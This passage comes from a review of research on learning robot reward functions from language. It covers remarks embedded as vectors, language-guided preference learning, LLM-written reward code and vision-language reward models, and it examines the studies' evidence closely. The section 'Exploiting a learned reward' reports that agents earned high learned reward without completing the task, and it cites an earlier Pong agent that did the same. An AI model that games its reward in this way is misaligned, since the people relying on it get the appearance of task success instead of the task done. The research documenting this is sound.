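Before any user arrives, the system learns a space that contains both trajectories and remarks. Its training data consists of pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A. One neural network turns each trajectory into a point φ, and a pretrained language model called T5 turns the sentence into an arrow ψ. Training adjusts both networks to raise

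sigmoid( ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) ),

where the sigmoid converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The value is high when the sentence's arrow points in the same direction as the step from A to B. With enough pairs, "move farther from the stove" comes to stand for roughly the same step wherever a trajectory starts.

The training sentences only describe differences, so "Move faster" is the right label whenever B is faster than A, even if no user wants a faster robot. The same space can therefore be used for users with opposite preferences.

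A user then watches a single trajectory, represented by the point φ, and types a remark. The system adds the remark's vector, ψ, to get a new point, φ̂ = φ + ψ. This point represents an imagined trajectory that resembles the one the user watched but stays farther from the stove. The robot never has to find or perform this trajectory. The system assumes the user would prefer it to the real one and fits the reward to this preference with the Bradley-Terry model.

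Used as a single comparison, the remark provides at most one bit of information. But the user could have commented on something else, and presumably mentioned the stove because that change mattered most to them. The system therefore takes other remarks from its collection, adds each one's vector to φ, and assumes that the user would also prefer φ̂ to all of these imagined trajectories.

Suppose trajectories have only two dimensions, distance from the stove and speed, and the user watches one at (−0.5, −0.3), which is close to the stove and rather slow. The instruction "Move farther from the stove" adds (1, 0), giving an imagined trajectory at (0.5, −0.3). "Move faster" would have added (0, 1), giving (−0.5, 0.7). If the user prefers the more distant trajectory to the real one, distance has a positive weight, and if they also prefer it to the faster one, distance has a larger weight than speed.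 With weights of 2 for distance and 1 for speed, the real trajectory has a reward of −1.3, the more distant one 0.7 and the faster one −0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the user then has an 88 percent chance of preferring the more distant trajectory to the real one and a 73 percent chance of preferring it to the faster one.

In simulations, the system learned better from both kinds of inferred preference together than from either alone. But the extra inference could mislead the robot if people mention what is easiest to name instead of what matters most to them.

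The learned space is also imperfect. In tests on new trajectories and sentences, the arrow pointed the right way 84.9 percent of the time in one simulated environment and 82.9 percent in the other, so about one remark in six would have moved the imagined trajectory the wrong way.

Yang and colleagues also tried using the space without learning a reward. After each remark, the robot searched a fixed set of trajectories for the one that best matched the requested change. This improved its behaviour, but each step ignored earlier remarks, so the robot could alternate between good trajectories without reaching the best one. A learned reward avoids this because it is fitted to every remark so far.

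### Ten people and a spoon

In the user study, a spoon hung on the wall of a toy kitchen above a pan on the stove. The robot had to fetch the spoon without passing over the pan, and users could decide how fast it should move. Each person gave 20 written remarks and made 20 preference choices; half started with the remarks and half with the choices. The system showed them trajectories picked at random from 32 recordings. After every five answers, it showed the trajectory that scored highest under the reward learned so far, and the person rated it from 1 to 5.

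These ratings are the best evidence that the robot learned more from each remark than from each choice. Over the 20 queries, the area under the rating curve was significantly higher for remarks than for choices (p < 0.05). However, ratings for the language method dropped from the fifth remark to the tenth. Yang and colleagues suggest that the early ratings may have been high by chance in such a small group, or that people were more lenient when they had watched the robot only five times.

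The paper's headline figure, a 23.9 percent higher average score for language, comes from a survey after the experiment. The survey measured impressions, such as how quickly the robot seemed to adapt and how much people trusted it, so the figure is weaker evidence about the reward itself.

Giving a written comment took 11.3 percent less time than making a choice, including the typing. This is mainly because a user has to watch two trajectories before choosing but only one before commenting. Halving the viewing saved much less than half the time, so writing a comment almost certainly took longer than making a choice. The time advantage should therefore grow with the length of the robot's movements, and would probably disappear for clips as short as those that Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared.

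The survey also asked which qualities people found satisfactory in each method. They could tick the same quality for both.

| Quality | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

More people found comparisons convenient than language. Hirota and colleagues attribute this to a choice between two options being easier to give than a written remark. With ten people, a difference of two could easily be chance, but it is consistent with the timing results. Each answer in language probably took more effort, which was offset by people having less to watch. Speaking instead of typing might narrow the difference, especially as several users wrote long sentences.

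### A favourable test for language

The comparison method in this study was a weak baseline because it used random pairs of trajectories. Identifying the best of 32 trajectories takes only five bits, so 20 well-chosen questions could have been more than enough. Jamieson and Nowak's results suggest how much efficiency a learner can lose by choosing its questions at random.

Hirota and colleagues developed a way to choose questions, but only for language. Their system looks for a trajectory where the robot is unsure which remark it will receive, but a user with any particular reward in mind would be fairly sure what to say. Another ten people tried both this method and random selection, and gave this method 8.31 percent higher scores in the survey. The learning curves did not differ significantly (p < 0.33), perhaps because 20 random picks from 32 trajectories already include most of the useful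 ones. Neither study tested language against well-chosen comparisons.

The users also had help with their wording. The study's instructions offered three sample remarks: "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon". These correspond to speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, the three features the researchers had used to generate the training sentences. The same ten people had also just finished an experiment in which they gave the robot up to ten remarks. They therefore knew in advance what the robot could understand, much like the teachers and learners in Sumers and colleagues' games, who could both see the colours and shapes.

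The grounding data for this one scene consisted of 321 robot trajectories and 496 sentences. The sentences took little work, since the researchers wrote a short list for each feature and had GPT-3.5 produce variations. Measurements of the three features determined which sentences fitted which pair of trajectories, so nobody had to describe the trajectories one by one. However, someone had to choose those features and record the trajectories. At half a minute each, the recordings alone would take about two hours and forty minutes. That is a lot of preparation to save each user a ninth of the time on 20 answers, although any number of later users could benefit.

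Yang and colleagues say that the model is limited to feedback about objects in its training data, so it would not cover a different kitchen. Hirota and colleagues add that the model was built for remarks about one feature at a time, and that people in real life say vaguer things, such as "Be careful around that stove."

### When people can't find the words

People have everyday words for speed and distance, but not for many other qualities of movement. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, worked with a small four-legged robot that was supposed to move in a way that looked happy, nervous or playful. Most people can't tell pacing from trotting or say which looks more playful, but they may well recognize playful movement when they see it.

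Their system uses a description to get started and a ranking to refine the result:

1. The user describes the behaviour, for example as "playful".
2. GPT-4 has a set of examples in which an expert matched descriptions to reward settings. From these it proposes four candidate settings, each made up of five numbers for speed, body tilt and three kinds of gait.
3. The robot performs all four. It can do so immediately because the researchers trained its policy in advance on the whole range of settings.
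4. The user ranks the four performances, which amounts to six pairwise comparisons, and the system adjusts the five numbers to fit the ranking.

In simulations with five emotions, the average squared error in the settings was 0.223 when the language model's proposal was combined with rankings, 0.455 for rankings of random candidates and 0.821 for the proposal alone. The description gave the system a good region to search, and the rankings then narrowed the search within it. DemPref does the same with a demonstration instead of a description.

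Five people then tried the methods on the real robot, with two behaviours each, in sessions of about 20 minutes. They rated from 1 to 7 how well the results matched what they wanted. The combination averaged 5.5, ranking alone 4.0 and a single description 3.9. When people could watch the robot and then revise their description, the average was only 4.2. They preferred the combination to the other methods 76.67 percent of the time, which corresponds to 23 of 30 pairings.

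Clark and colleagues conclude that giving accurate feedback in words "can be more onerous than rankings", but this is their interpretation of the results, since they didn't measure workload. The ratings do suggest that a second description contributed less than a ranking. The human ranking also seems hard to replace. In a separate study, 11 people rated videos of the robot, giving an average score of 3.9 when the language model had ranked its own candidates and 5.5 for the full method.

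The results are compatible with those from the spoon experiment. In that experiment, people had words for everything that mattered and the robot had learned those words, whereas "nervous" leaves most of the movement unspecified. Ranking alone was again at a disadvantage, because four random candidates are unlikely to include anything close to playful.

### Reasons attached to comparisons

Another way to combine the two is to ask people why they prefer one trajectory to another. Suppose a robot should pick up boxes large enough to store toys, and in every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward for red boxes fits people's choices as well as a reward for large ones. If the robot later finds a large blue box beside a small red one, it may pick up the red one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues,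 2026) adds a short reason to each choice, such as "because the cube is larger".

Their method also uses a space shared by trajectories and sentences. If φ is a trajectory's point and ψ the direction of the reason, the system splits φ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

φ_along = ( φ · ψ / |ψ|² ) ψ,  φ_rest = φ − φ_along.

Training then requires the reward from φ_along to account for the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, the reward from φ_rest must also be about equal for the two trajectories. If colour ends up in φ_rest, it can no longer explain why the person chose the large red box.

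In one experiment, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when the robot had to place it. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often the reward model still favoured the right trajectory in the picking task. A model trained only on picking was right 54 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Training on both tasks without reasons raised this to 60 percent, and adding the reasons in a simpler way raised it to 62. The new method, with its split into two parts, reached 82 percent. The gap was larger when the models worked from camera images. The new method was right 71 percent of the time, while models without reasons were right only 17 percent of the time, so they were mostly following colour.

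With four training tasks instead of two, the stricter method was more accurate than the model without reasons on picking (77 against 71 percent) but slightly less accurate on pulling (86 against 91 percent).

In this method, the written reason identifies which feature a choice was about. The system still has to learn what that feature looks like from the comparisons, because the language model is frozen and the network that processes trajectories learns only from the pairs. This took 1,000 comparisons per task. People might not have to explain every choice, however, because accuracy on the picking task was still 78 percent when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason.

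In these experiments a program, rather than a person, made every choice and supplied every reason. In the main test with cubes, the reason was always the same correct sentence. Real users might give reasons that are vague, incomplete or made up afterwards. The experiments show that a good reason can prevent a particular kind of mistake, but they did not test whether people will provide good reasons or measure how much longer it would take them.

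### Dimensions that users name

A single choice can also be hard to make when each attempt is better in a different way. In one task from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a robot transfers toast to a plate. One attempt may use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. The system lets people name dimensions such as "hygiene" or "speed" and choose the better attempt on each one rather than overall.

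The reward model is a vision-language model that takes the video and the name of one dimension, and scores the video on that dimension. Because it starts from a pretrained model, it can in principle treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same. The policy then learns from recorded attempts labelled with their scores on every dimension. To get good behaviour, the researchers give the policy high scores as targets.

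They tested each method 20 times on each of four tasks with a real robot arm. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training input | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices on named dimensions | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |
| Overall choices, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| Overall choices, more pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
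| Imitation, including the robot's own successes | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |

The toast task gives the clearest evidence on sample efficiency. People compared 295 pairs of videos and made 1,477 choices on named dimensions, about five per pair. In the third row of the table, they made 1,492 overall choices, each on a different pair, and the robot did far worse. Comparing more pairs did not make up for the missing detail.

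Choices on named dimensions were also quicker to collect, at about 1.85 times the speed per choice, because people could make several choices from one viewing of the videos. A pair with five choices would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one.

Language doesn't account for all of the 38-point improvement over the next-best method. In the bowl task, the robot had to put a cube in whichever bowl the researchers specified, and a single scale of overall quality can't represent a changing target. Without that task, the lead is 33 points. In simulations, the method still performed better when the researchers used a separate output for each dimension and no words, so some of the benefit comes from keeping the dimensions separate. How the policy uses the scores also matters. When the researchers averaged them into one number in a simulated task with two objects, success fell from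 84 to 18 percent, below the 73 to 79 percent for overall choices.

People wrote their own dimensions only in the toast task, where they produced 41 different labels across six topics. In the other three tasks, the researchers fixed the list of dimensions in advance. The paper doesn't report how many people made the choices, and its list of contributions credits three authors with work that included collecting those choices. The study is therefore much better evidence about what a robot can learn from this kind of input than about how easily ordinary users can provide it.

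### Questions about what was left out

The robot can also use words to communicate with the person, as one participant in Palan and colleagues' study had wanted. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, while the distance to a nearby laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just couldn't attend to everything at once. The system looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

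This asks people to repeat the part they have already struggled with. A later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), therefore replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that the person demonstrated well, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pairs of trajectories that should be most informative to compare, which tend to differ in the neglected features. Before the comparisons, the person is told which features these are and asked to focus on them.

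Twelve people tried the system with and without the adjusted starting beliefs, and with and without the explanation. Each person answered ten questions for each of two tasks under all four conditions, or 80 questions in total. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and lowered people's reported workload.

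The effects are clear for a study of twelve people, but the experimenters simplified the problem. They told every participant what the robot should optimize for, and they gave the robot the correct list of neglected features instead of having it infer them. The comparisons used simulated trajectories.

The explanation had drawbacks too. People did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference. One participant "liked balancing" the features instead of concentrating on one, and simulations suggest that this balancing is useful. When only one feature had been neglected, explanations helped during the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse, because answers about a single feature don't show how to weigh it against the others.

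Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of the twelve people in their earlier study, who had given extra demonstrations by moving a real robot arm by hand. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, physical demand averaged 31.7 for demonstrations and 3.8 for comparisons. Overall workload was 24.2 for demonstrations and 17.4 for comparisons, but this difference was not significant and almost disappeared when physical demand was excluded. Comparisons required less physical effort but not clearly less mental effort. Participants did not give their input in language in either study, so the results don't test Roy's claim that language is less demanding than demonstrations.

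### People who can't easily steer a robot

Few of these participants resemble the non-technical users Roy has in mind. The ten people in the spoon experiment were 24 years old on average and rated their experience with machine learning at an average of 4.1 out of 5. Seven had interacted with a robot before. The second group of ten gave the same average rating, and all had used a robot. The twelve people who answered Merker and colleagues' targeted questions were also about 24 on average. Sumers and colleagues' study of crowd workers is still better evidence that members of the public can teach in their own words, although the workers taught characters in a game.

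Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, recruited ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, whose average age was 45. The participants watched recordings of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then said how fast it should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. Everyone tried three methods in random order: a questionnaire, pairwise comparisons, and free comments in speech or text.

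The comments took 6 minutes and 16 seconds on average and ranged from 4 to 226 words. The comparison method required 153 choices, and participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. Participants rated comments as less burdensome than comparisons on every part of the workload questionnaire.

Much of this difference arose because the researchers asked about all 153 possible pairs instead of picking the most useful ones. But each choice also took about 44 seconds, roughly ten times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors took. Even 20 choices, the number Yang and colleagues asked for, would have taken nearly 15 minutes. For people who tire quickly, the number of comparisons may matter more than how easy each one is.

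The questionnaire was faster than either comments or comparisons, at 4 minutes and 10 seconds. Participants found comments less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but on average reported slightly more effort and frustration with them. The researchers attribute the extra effort and frustration to one participant who had just done the comparisons. When a robot has only a few settings with familiar names, a short questionnaire may therefore be a stronger alternative to language than comparisons are.

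The system used a language model to turn the comments into decision trees that set the robot's speed, distance and announcements. Occupational therapists judged the rules to be safe and true to what the users wanted. The study supports the claim that language is accessible, but because the system doesn't learn a reward, it doesn't support the claim that a reward model needs less feedback when it is given in language. The study also left out some people who might find language difficult, because participants had to be proficient in English and comfortable giving feedback by speech, text or another accessible method. Participants rated their ease with technology at 4.4 out of 5.

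## Tests of pretrained models that turn descriptions into rewards

A reward model trained from scratch needs grounding data from each environment before a user can specify a reward in words. Pretrained models draw on data that others have already collected. A large language model has learned from text that cups belong in cupboards, and a vision-language model has learned from captioned images what a cup looks like. If this knowledge is enough to compute a reward, the user only has to describe the task.

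Researchers have used pretrained models to write the reward as code, to label preferences according to a description, and to score video against an instruction. In each case, someone has to supply more than the written description or instruction.

### Writing the reward as code

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 to write rewards in two steps. GPT-4 first expands the user's request into a description of the movement by filling in a template. It then turns this description into code that sets the targets and weights of ready-made reward terms. For the request "Stand with your body 30 centimetres off the ground", the code would amount to something like this:

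```
target_height = 0.30
weight = 1.0
reward = -weight * abs(body_height - target_height)
```

The full reward adds up several such penalties:

R(s, a) = − Σ wᵢ · n( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) ),

where ψᵢ is a target, rᵢ measures how far the robot is from it, n turns that distance into a penalty, and wᵢ is the weight. A planner then works out movements that earn a high reward and revises its plan at every step. Because the robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error, the user sees the result immediately and can correct it in words. The system depends on this feedback, since it has no other measure of success.

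The system reliably handled 90 percent of 17 tasks for two simulated robots, one four-legged and the other an arm with a hand. A version in which the language model chose from a fixed list of skills instead handled 50 percent. The researchers say such rewards could let non-technical users steer robots, but experts had already written the template and the reward terms. If no term measures how full a cup is, the user can't ask for a full one. MacGlashan and colleagues' symbols had the same limitation, although GPT-4 can combine the available terms in ways nobody listed.

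Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, did without ready-made terms. GPT-4 receives a task description and the source code of the simulated environment, and writes the whole reward function. For a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation, one first draft looked roughly like this:

```
rotation_reward = exp(-20 * rotation_error)
distance_reward = distance_to_nearest_fingertip
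total_reward = rotation_reward + distance_reward
```

The second line rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. A later version replaced it with a term that grows as the nearest fingertip approaches, and added a penalty for turning the object too fast.

Eureka improves its rewards by testing them. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs without errors. The system measures how well the policies perform the task, then prompts GPT-4 for 16 improved versions of the best reward function, including a record of how its components changed during training. With five separate runs of five rounds each, Eureka generates up to 400 reward functions per task.

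Eureka's final rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, even though the learning algorithm used settings chosen to suit the human rewards. However, Eureka needs a hand-written reward, the task metric, to tell which policies are best. On 20 of the tasks, this metric is sparse (1 for success and 0 otherwise), and Eureka turns it into a denser reward. As with Goyal and colleagues' bonus, the words help the agent learn, but a hand-written rule still defines success.

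The method saves experts a lot of work. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error. The method is less useful to people who can't write a success metric or a simulator. Ma and colleagues also describe a version that revises rewards using written human feedback, which is closer to specifying the task in words.

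### Labelling preferences from a description

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a language model can also judge outcomes directly. According to *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), that work dealt with text-based games such as negotiations, so the model never had to recognise a physical object. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues point out that scoring an agent's attempts throughout training takes many queries to the language model.

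Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, have the language model label preferences before any training begins. Their method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), has two stages:

1. Two copies of the language model Gemini 3 hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They start from a short task description and a list of what the environment can measure. They agree on a few features, such as the share of people in critical condition, and write a small program to compute each one. They also estimate the range of values it is likely to take.
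2. The system invents pairs of outcomes by choosing values within those ranges. It looks for pairs on which the rewards that fit all earlier answers disagree most. The language model reads the user's description and chooses the better outcome, by majority vote over three queries. The system then finds feature weights that fit the answers.

The reward is the weighted sum of the features. Each pair differs in at most two features, so a question might be whether few critical cases under a strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. The language model thus does much the same job as Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

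The researchers tested EARS on three simulated problems: setting Covid-19 restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. Each problem had two possible goals, defined by different true reward functions. To evaluate a learned reward, they compared its ranking of 500 trajectories with the true reward's ranking. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

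A language model wrote two kinds of description for each goal. For the privileged description, it had the code of the true reward function and could state exact trade-offs. In one example, a one-percentage-point rise in critical cases is as bad as the strictest level of restrictions. The realistic description was based on a summary of the reward and resembles what a careful person might write. It gives priorities, such as keeping society "as open as possible", but no numbers.

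In the comparison method, direct prompting, Gemini 3 writes the reward code from the same description, without Eureka's rounds of testing. The table shows results for four of the six goals.

| Goal | Direct, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct, privileged | EARS, privileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid: few critical cases, loose and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
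| Insulin: low cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: high average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Extra detail in the description made surprisingly little difference. For the insulin goal based on health risk, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description of the goal, within the margin of error of its scores with either description. The main difficulty seems to have been turning the description into a formula in one step. EARS used the same descriptions much more effectively by having the model answer many small questions.

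The choice of features also affected the scores. In a version that learned from simulated comparisons, the researchers replaced the features from the conversation with the environment's raw measurements. The score for one insulin goal fell from 0.74 to 0.44, and the score for the other fell from 0.71 to 0.07.

These results are a rare test of a description against preference comparisons. On the insulin goals, EARS scored 0.85 and 0.89 with a realistic description, and 0.74 and 0.71 with 2,000 simulated comparisons based on the true reward, including some random errors. On the Covid goal in the table, it scored 0.74 with the description and 0.94 with the comparisons. Even at four seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would take a person more than two hours, while a page of text might take half an hour to write.

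This experiment comes closest so far to testing Roy's claim that language needs fewer inputs than rankings, and its results on the insulin task support the claim. But no person wrote a description or made a comparison, and the model that wrote the descriptions had information about the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open what kind of description real stakeholders can or should provide. They also didn't train any policies on the learned rewards, and Fu and colleagues' experiments show that an agent may fail to learn from a reward that is largely correct.

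EARS also needs far more computation than direct prompting. With three queries per comparison, labelling 1,000 comparisons takes 3,000 queries, whereas direct prompting can produce a reward function from a single query.

### What a description leaves out

On the two goals missing from the table, neither method reached 0.5 with either description. One of these goals adds a political penalty to the Covid reward, which subtracts 10 points for tightening the rules by one level when nobody is infected. This equals the penalty for a time step with the entire population in critical condition, and is 100 times the penalty for a time step under the strictest rules.

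The realistic description tells the agent to "be very hesitant" about adding restrictions when infections are low, but it also says that the primary goal is to keep critical cases low. No reader could infer from this that a single unnecessary tightening can outweigh almost everything else. The privileged description states the trade-off in rather technical terms, yet EARS scored only 0.32 with it. Few officials would want such a reward, so the low scores partly reflect the strangeness of the target reward.

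The other goal combines traffic speed, smooth driving and safe distances. With the realistic description, EARS scored about zero and direct prompting scored 0.27, the one clear exception to EARS's advantage. The goal in that description is a "sweet spot" between the aims, but the true reward weights unsafe distances only a tenth as much as the other terms. Safety is also described as the absolute baseline, but a crash earns a reward of 0, and a sufficiently jerky drive without a crash can earn less. A language model that followed the description would probably rank the crash lower. The missing weights can't fully explain EARS's low score, because it reached only 0.20 with the privileged description, which states them.

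The insulin descriptions also leave out details. They refer to a healthy range of blood sugar without defining it, but a language model can supply the range from general medical knowledge. It can't infer from general knowledge how much a particular government minds imposing an unpopular rule. Leaving out facts that most people would agree on therefore seems safer than leaving out the user's own trade-offs.

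Gaps in a description may also be harder to detect than gaps in a set of comparisons. If a person has never compared two outcomes that differ in noise, a system can detect that it has no evidence about noise. If a description doesn't mention noise, a language model will still choose an outcome when prompted, and the system treats this choice as evidence about the user. The system could instead ask the user, as Merker and colleagues' robot does when a demonstrator has neglected a feature.

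### Scoring images and video

A robot in a kitchen usually has camera images instead of exact measurements. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 using vision-language models as reward models without further training. In their 2026 survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues explain that a model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images, turns the camera image and the instruction into two lists of numbers. The similarity between the lists is the reward. They caution that this score reflects how well the image matches the words in general and isn't a calibrated measure of progress.

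Sontakke and colleagues did the same with video, using a model trained on clips of people doing everyday tasks. They tested it on three simulated tasks in which a robot closed a drawer, closed a door or pressed a button. Agents trained with one sentence per task earned more than twice the reward of agents that learned from one demonstration through inverse reinforcement learning, even though the latter had access to the simulation's exact state. However, those inverse reinforcement learning methods usually need many demonstrations.

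The wording also had to suit the model. For the door, the researchers used the sentence "robot closing black box", presumably because the simulated door looks like a black box. An ordinary user would be more likely to call it a door.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can judge how well real robots perform tasks. Each model received an instruction and a video of a robot's attempt, and rated the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They also trained two models of their own on 45,072 examples, most of which came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations.

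Because demonstrations almost always succeed, a model trained only on them would see few examples of failure. The researchers created artificial failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Another 7,337 examples showed robots attempting tasks, with progress scored by people. Training without the artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error on the test from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

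The test covered 22 models and 2,831 human-checked examples. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.91, and the worst model had 1.61. Accuracy varied widely between video sources. GPT-5's average error, for example, was 0.28 on one and 1.37 on another. All the general models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

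### The effect of small errors

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks absent from the training data. The starting policy had learned from other demonstrations and received a picture of the goal. The table gives success rates in percent over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5 | 10 |
| Person judging each attempt | 75 | 90 |
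| RoboReward, larger model | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

The two models' average errors differed by only a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but the resulting success rates differed by 35 to 40 percentage points. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy also correlated strongly (0.83) with the agent's final performance.

An average error doesn't show which attempts a model misjudges. Gemini Robotics-ER gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when the monkey was still hovering above the towel. When the researchers prompted it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it generated a description in which the gripper grasped the handle and pulled. A robot trained on such scores learns to repeat the failures that scored high and gets a weaker learning signal from the successes that scored low.

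Judging the attempts took the person little effort by comparison. Training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt took at most 70, so the person judged at least 86 attempts as successful or not. Replacing these judgements with one instruction and a reward model lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points on one task and 10 on the other. But it also means nobody has to watch the robot while it trains, which may save more time than not having to judge the attempts.

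In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model without human scores. They took recordings from 24 sources, including robot demonstrations and videos of people, and assumed that later frames are closer to completion, so a frame 70 percent of the way through a recording is labeled 0.7. The assumption is crude, because a robot that hesitates makes no progress while time passes. On new recordings, the model's average error was 0.30, whereas always answering 0.5 would give 0.27 if the frames were spread evenly over each recording.

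The scores were still useful for choosing which attempts a robot should imitate. For each of four tasks, the researchers collected 60 attempts, scored them, and trained the policy to copy the better ones.

| Task | Starting policy (%) | Unadapted model's scores (%) | Adapted model's scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe in bowl | 38 | 45 | 57 |
| Can on cube | 43 | 32 | 55 |
| Open drawer | 47 | 18 | 62 |
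| Tissue out of box | 8 | 95 | 88 |

The unadapted model had already learned the general meanings of the words, but its scores made the robot worse at two of the tasks. Training the model further on recordings made the robots' improvement more consistent. These robots learned by imitation. When simulated agents instead learned by reinforcement from the adapted model's scores, success rose only from 55.6 to 58.9 percent. With RoboReward's larger model, success fell to 53.4 percent. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per method, so these small differences could be due to chance.

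### Exploiting a learned reward

Agents can exploit such errors systematically. A reward for progress may stay high after something has gone wrong, because the late stages of failed and successful attempts can look much alike. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores changes instead of progress. Its model learns only from recordings of successful attempts. Given an instruction and the last few images, it predicts how the scene should change over the next half second if the task is going well, and compares that prediction with what happens.

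The model represents both changes as arrows. Let θ be the angle between them, and let m be the length of the shorter arrow divided by that of the longer. The reward is then approximately

r = m · cos θ − 0.3 · (1 − m),

with values below −1 raised to −1. A change that matches the prediction exactly scores 1. One in the right direction but only half as large scores 0.35. If almost nothing changes, the score is about −0.3, and a change of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1.

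The researchers trained simulated agents to close a drawer and a microwave, using either Dream2Reward or a rival reward called Robo-Dopamine, which estimates progress. Agents trained with Robo-Dopamine learned neither task. At the 20 percent of test points where Robo-Dopamine gave its highest rewards, the agents had closed the microwave in only 0.5 percent of attempts, compared with every attempt at the corresponding points for Dream2Reward.

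This is clear evidence that agents can earn a high learned reward without doing the task, although the comparison comes from the developers of the better-performing method. It isn't evidence that language makes rewards easier to exploit. According to the survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, Robo-Dopamine also uses images of the goal, and the error was in judging progress. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent also exploited its reward, which was learned from comparisons.

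Dream2Reward also tested its reward without the instruction, which suggests how much the words contribute. On 400 attempts on real robots, the reward ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 95 percent of the time with the instruction and 80 percent without it, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of the information about success therefore came from the recordings and the current images. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations and all 166 failures came from a trained policy, so the model may partly have been distinguishing human control from robot control.

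### Relations, negation and new combinations

The advantage of composing goals in language depends on whether the reward model interprets relations correctly. Code can do this exactly if it has the objects' positions, because "behind the plate" becomes a comparison of two coordinates, which works for any pair of objects. A vision-language model has to recognise the relation in an image.

*Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested several models on finding the object that a phrase refers to. On average, they did worst on relations of direction. General vision-language models were better at vague relations such as nearness, while specialised models were better at clearly defined ones such as left and right. Phrases with several relations were harder for most models, though the performance of a specialised model with a compositional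 design held up on them. All types of model sometimes failed on negation. The tests didn't measure whether a model could provide a useful reward, but a model that can't find "the cup that isn't on the tray" is unlikely to reward a robot for fetching it.

A spatial relation can be ambiguous even to someone who understands the scene correctly. Lee and colleagues had to specify, in their instructions for checking examples, that "left" and "right" are from the viewpoint of the robot's base, or of the camera if the base isn't visible. A user standing opposite the robot may mean the reverse.

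RoboReward's test used task descriptions absent from training, so its results show some ability to handle new instructions. However, RoboReward reports errors by video source, not by type of instruction, and a new description may contain only familiar combinations of objects and relations. The experiments with scripted commands are still better evidence about new combinations.

### Demonstrations used to build the reward models

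Users of these systems don't have to demonstrate anything, but several of the reward models learned from demonstrations by other people.

| System | Demonstrations behind the reward | Other input besides the user's words |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | None for the reward | Reward terms, template, example of code |
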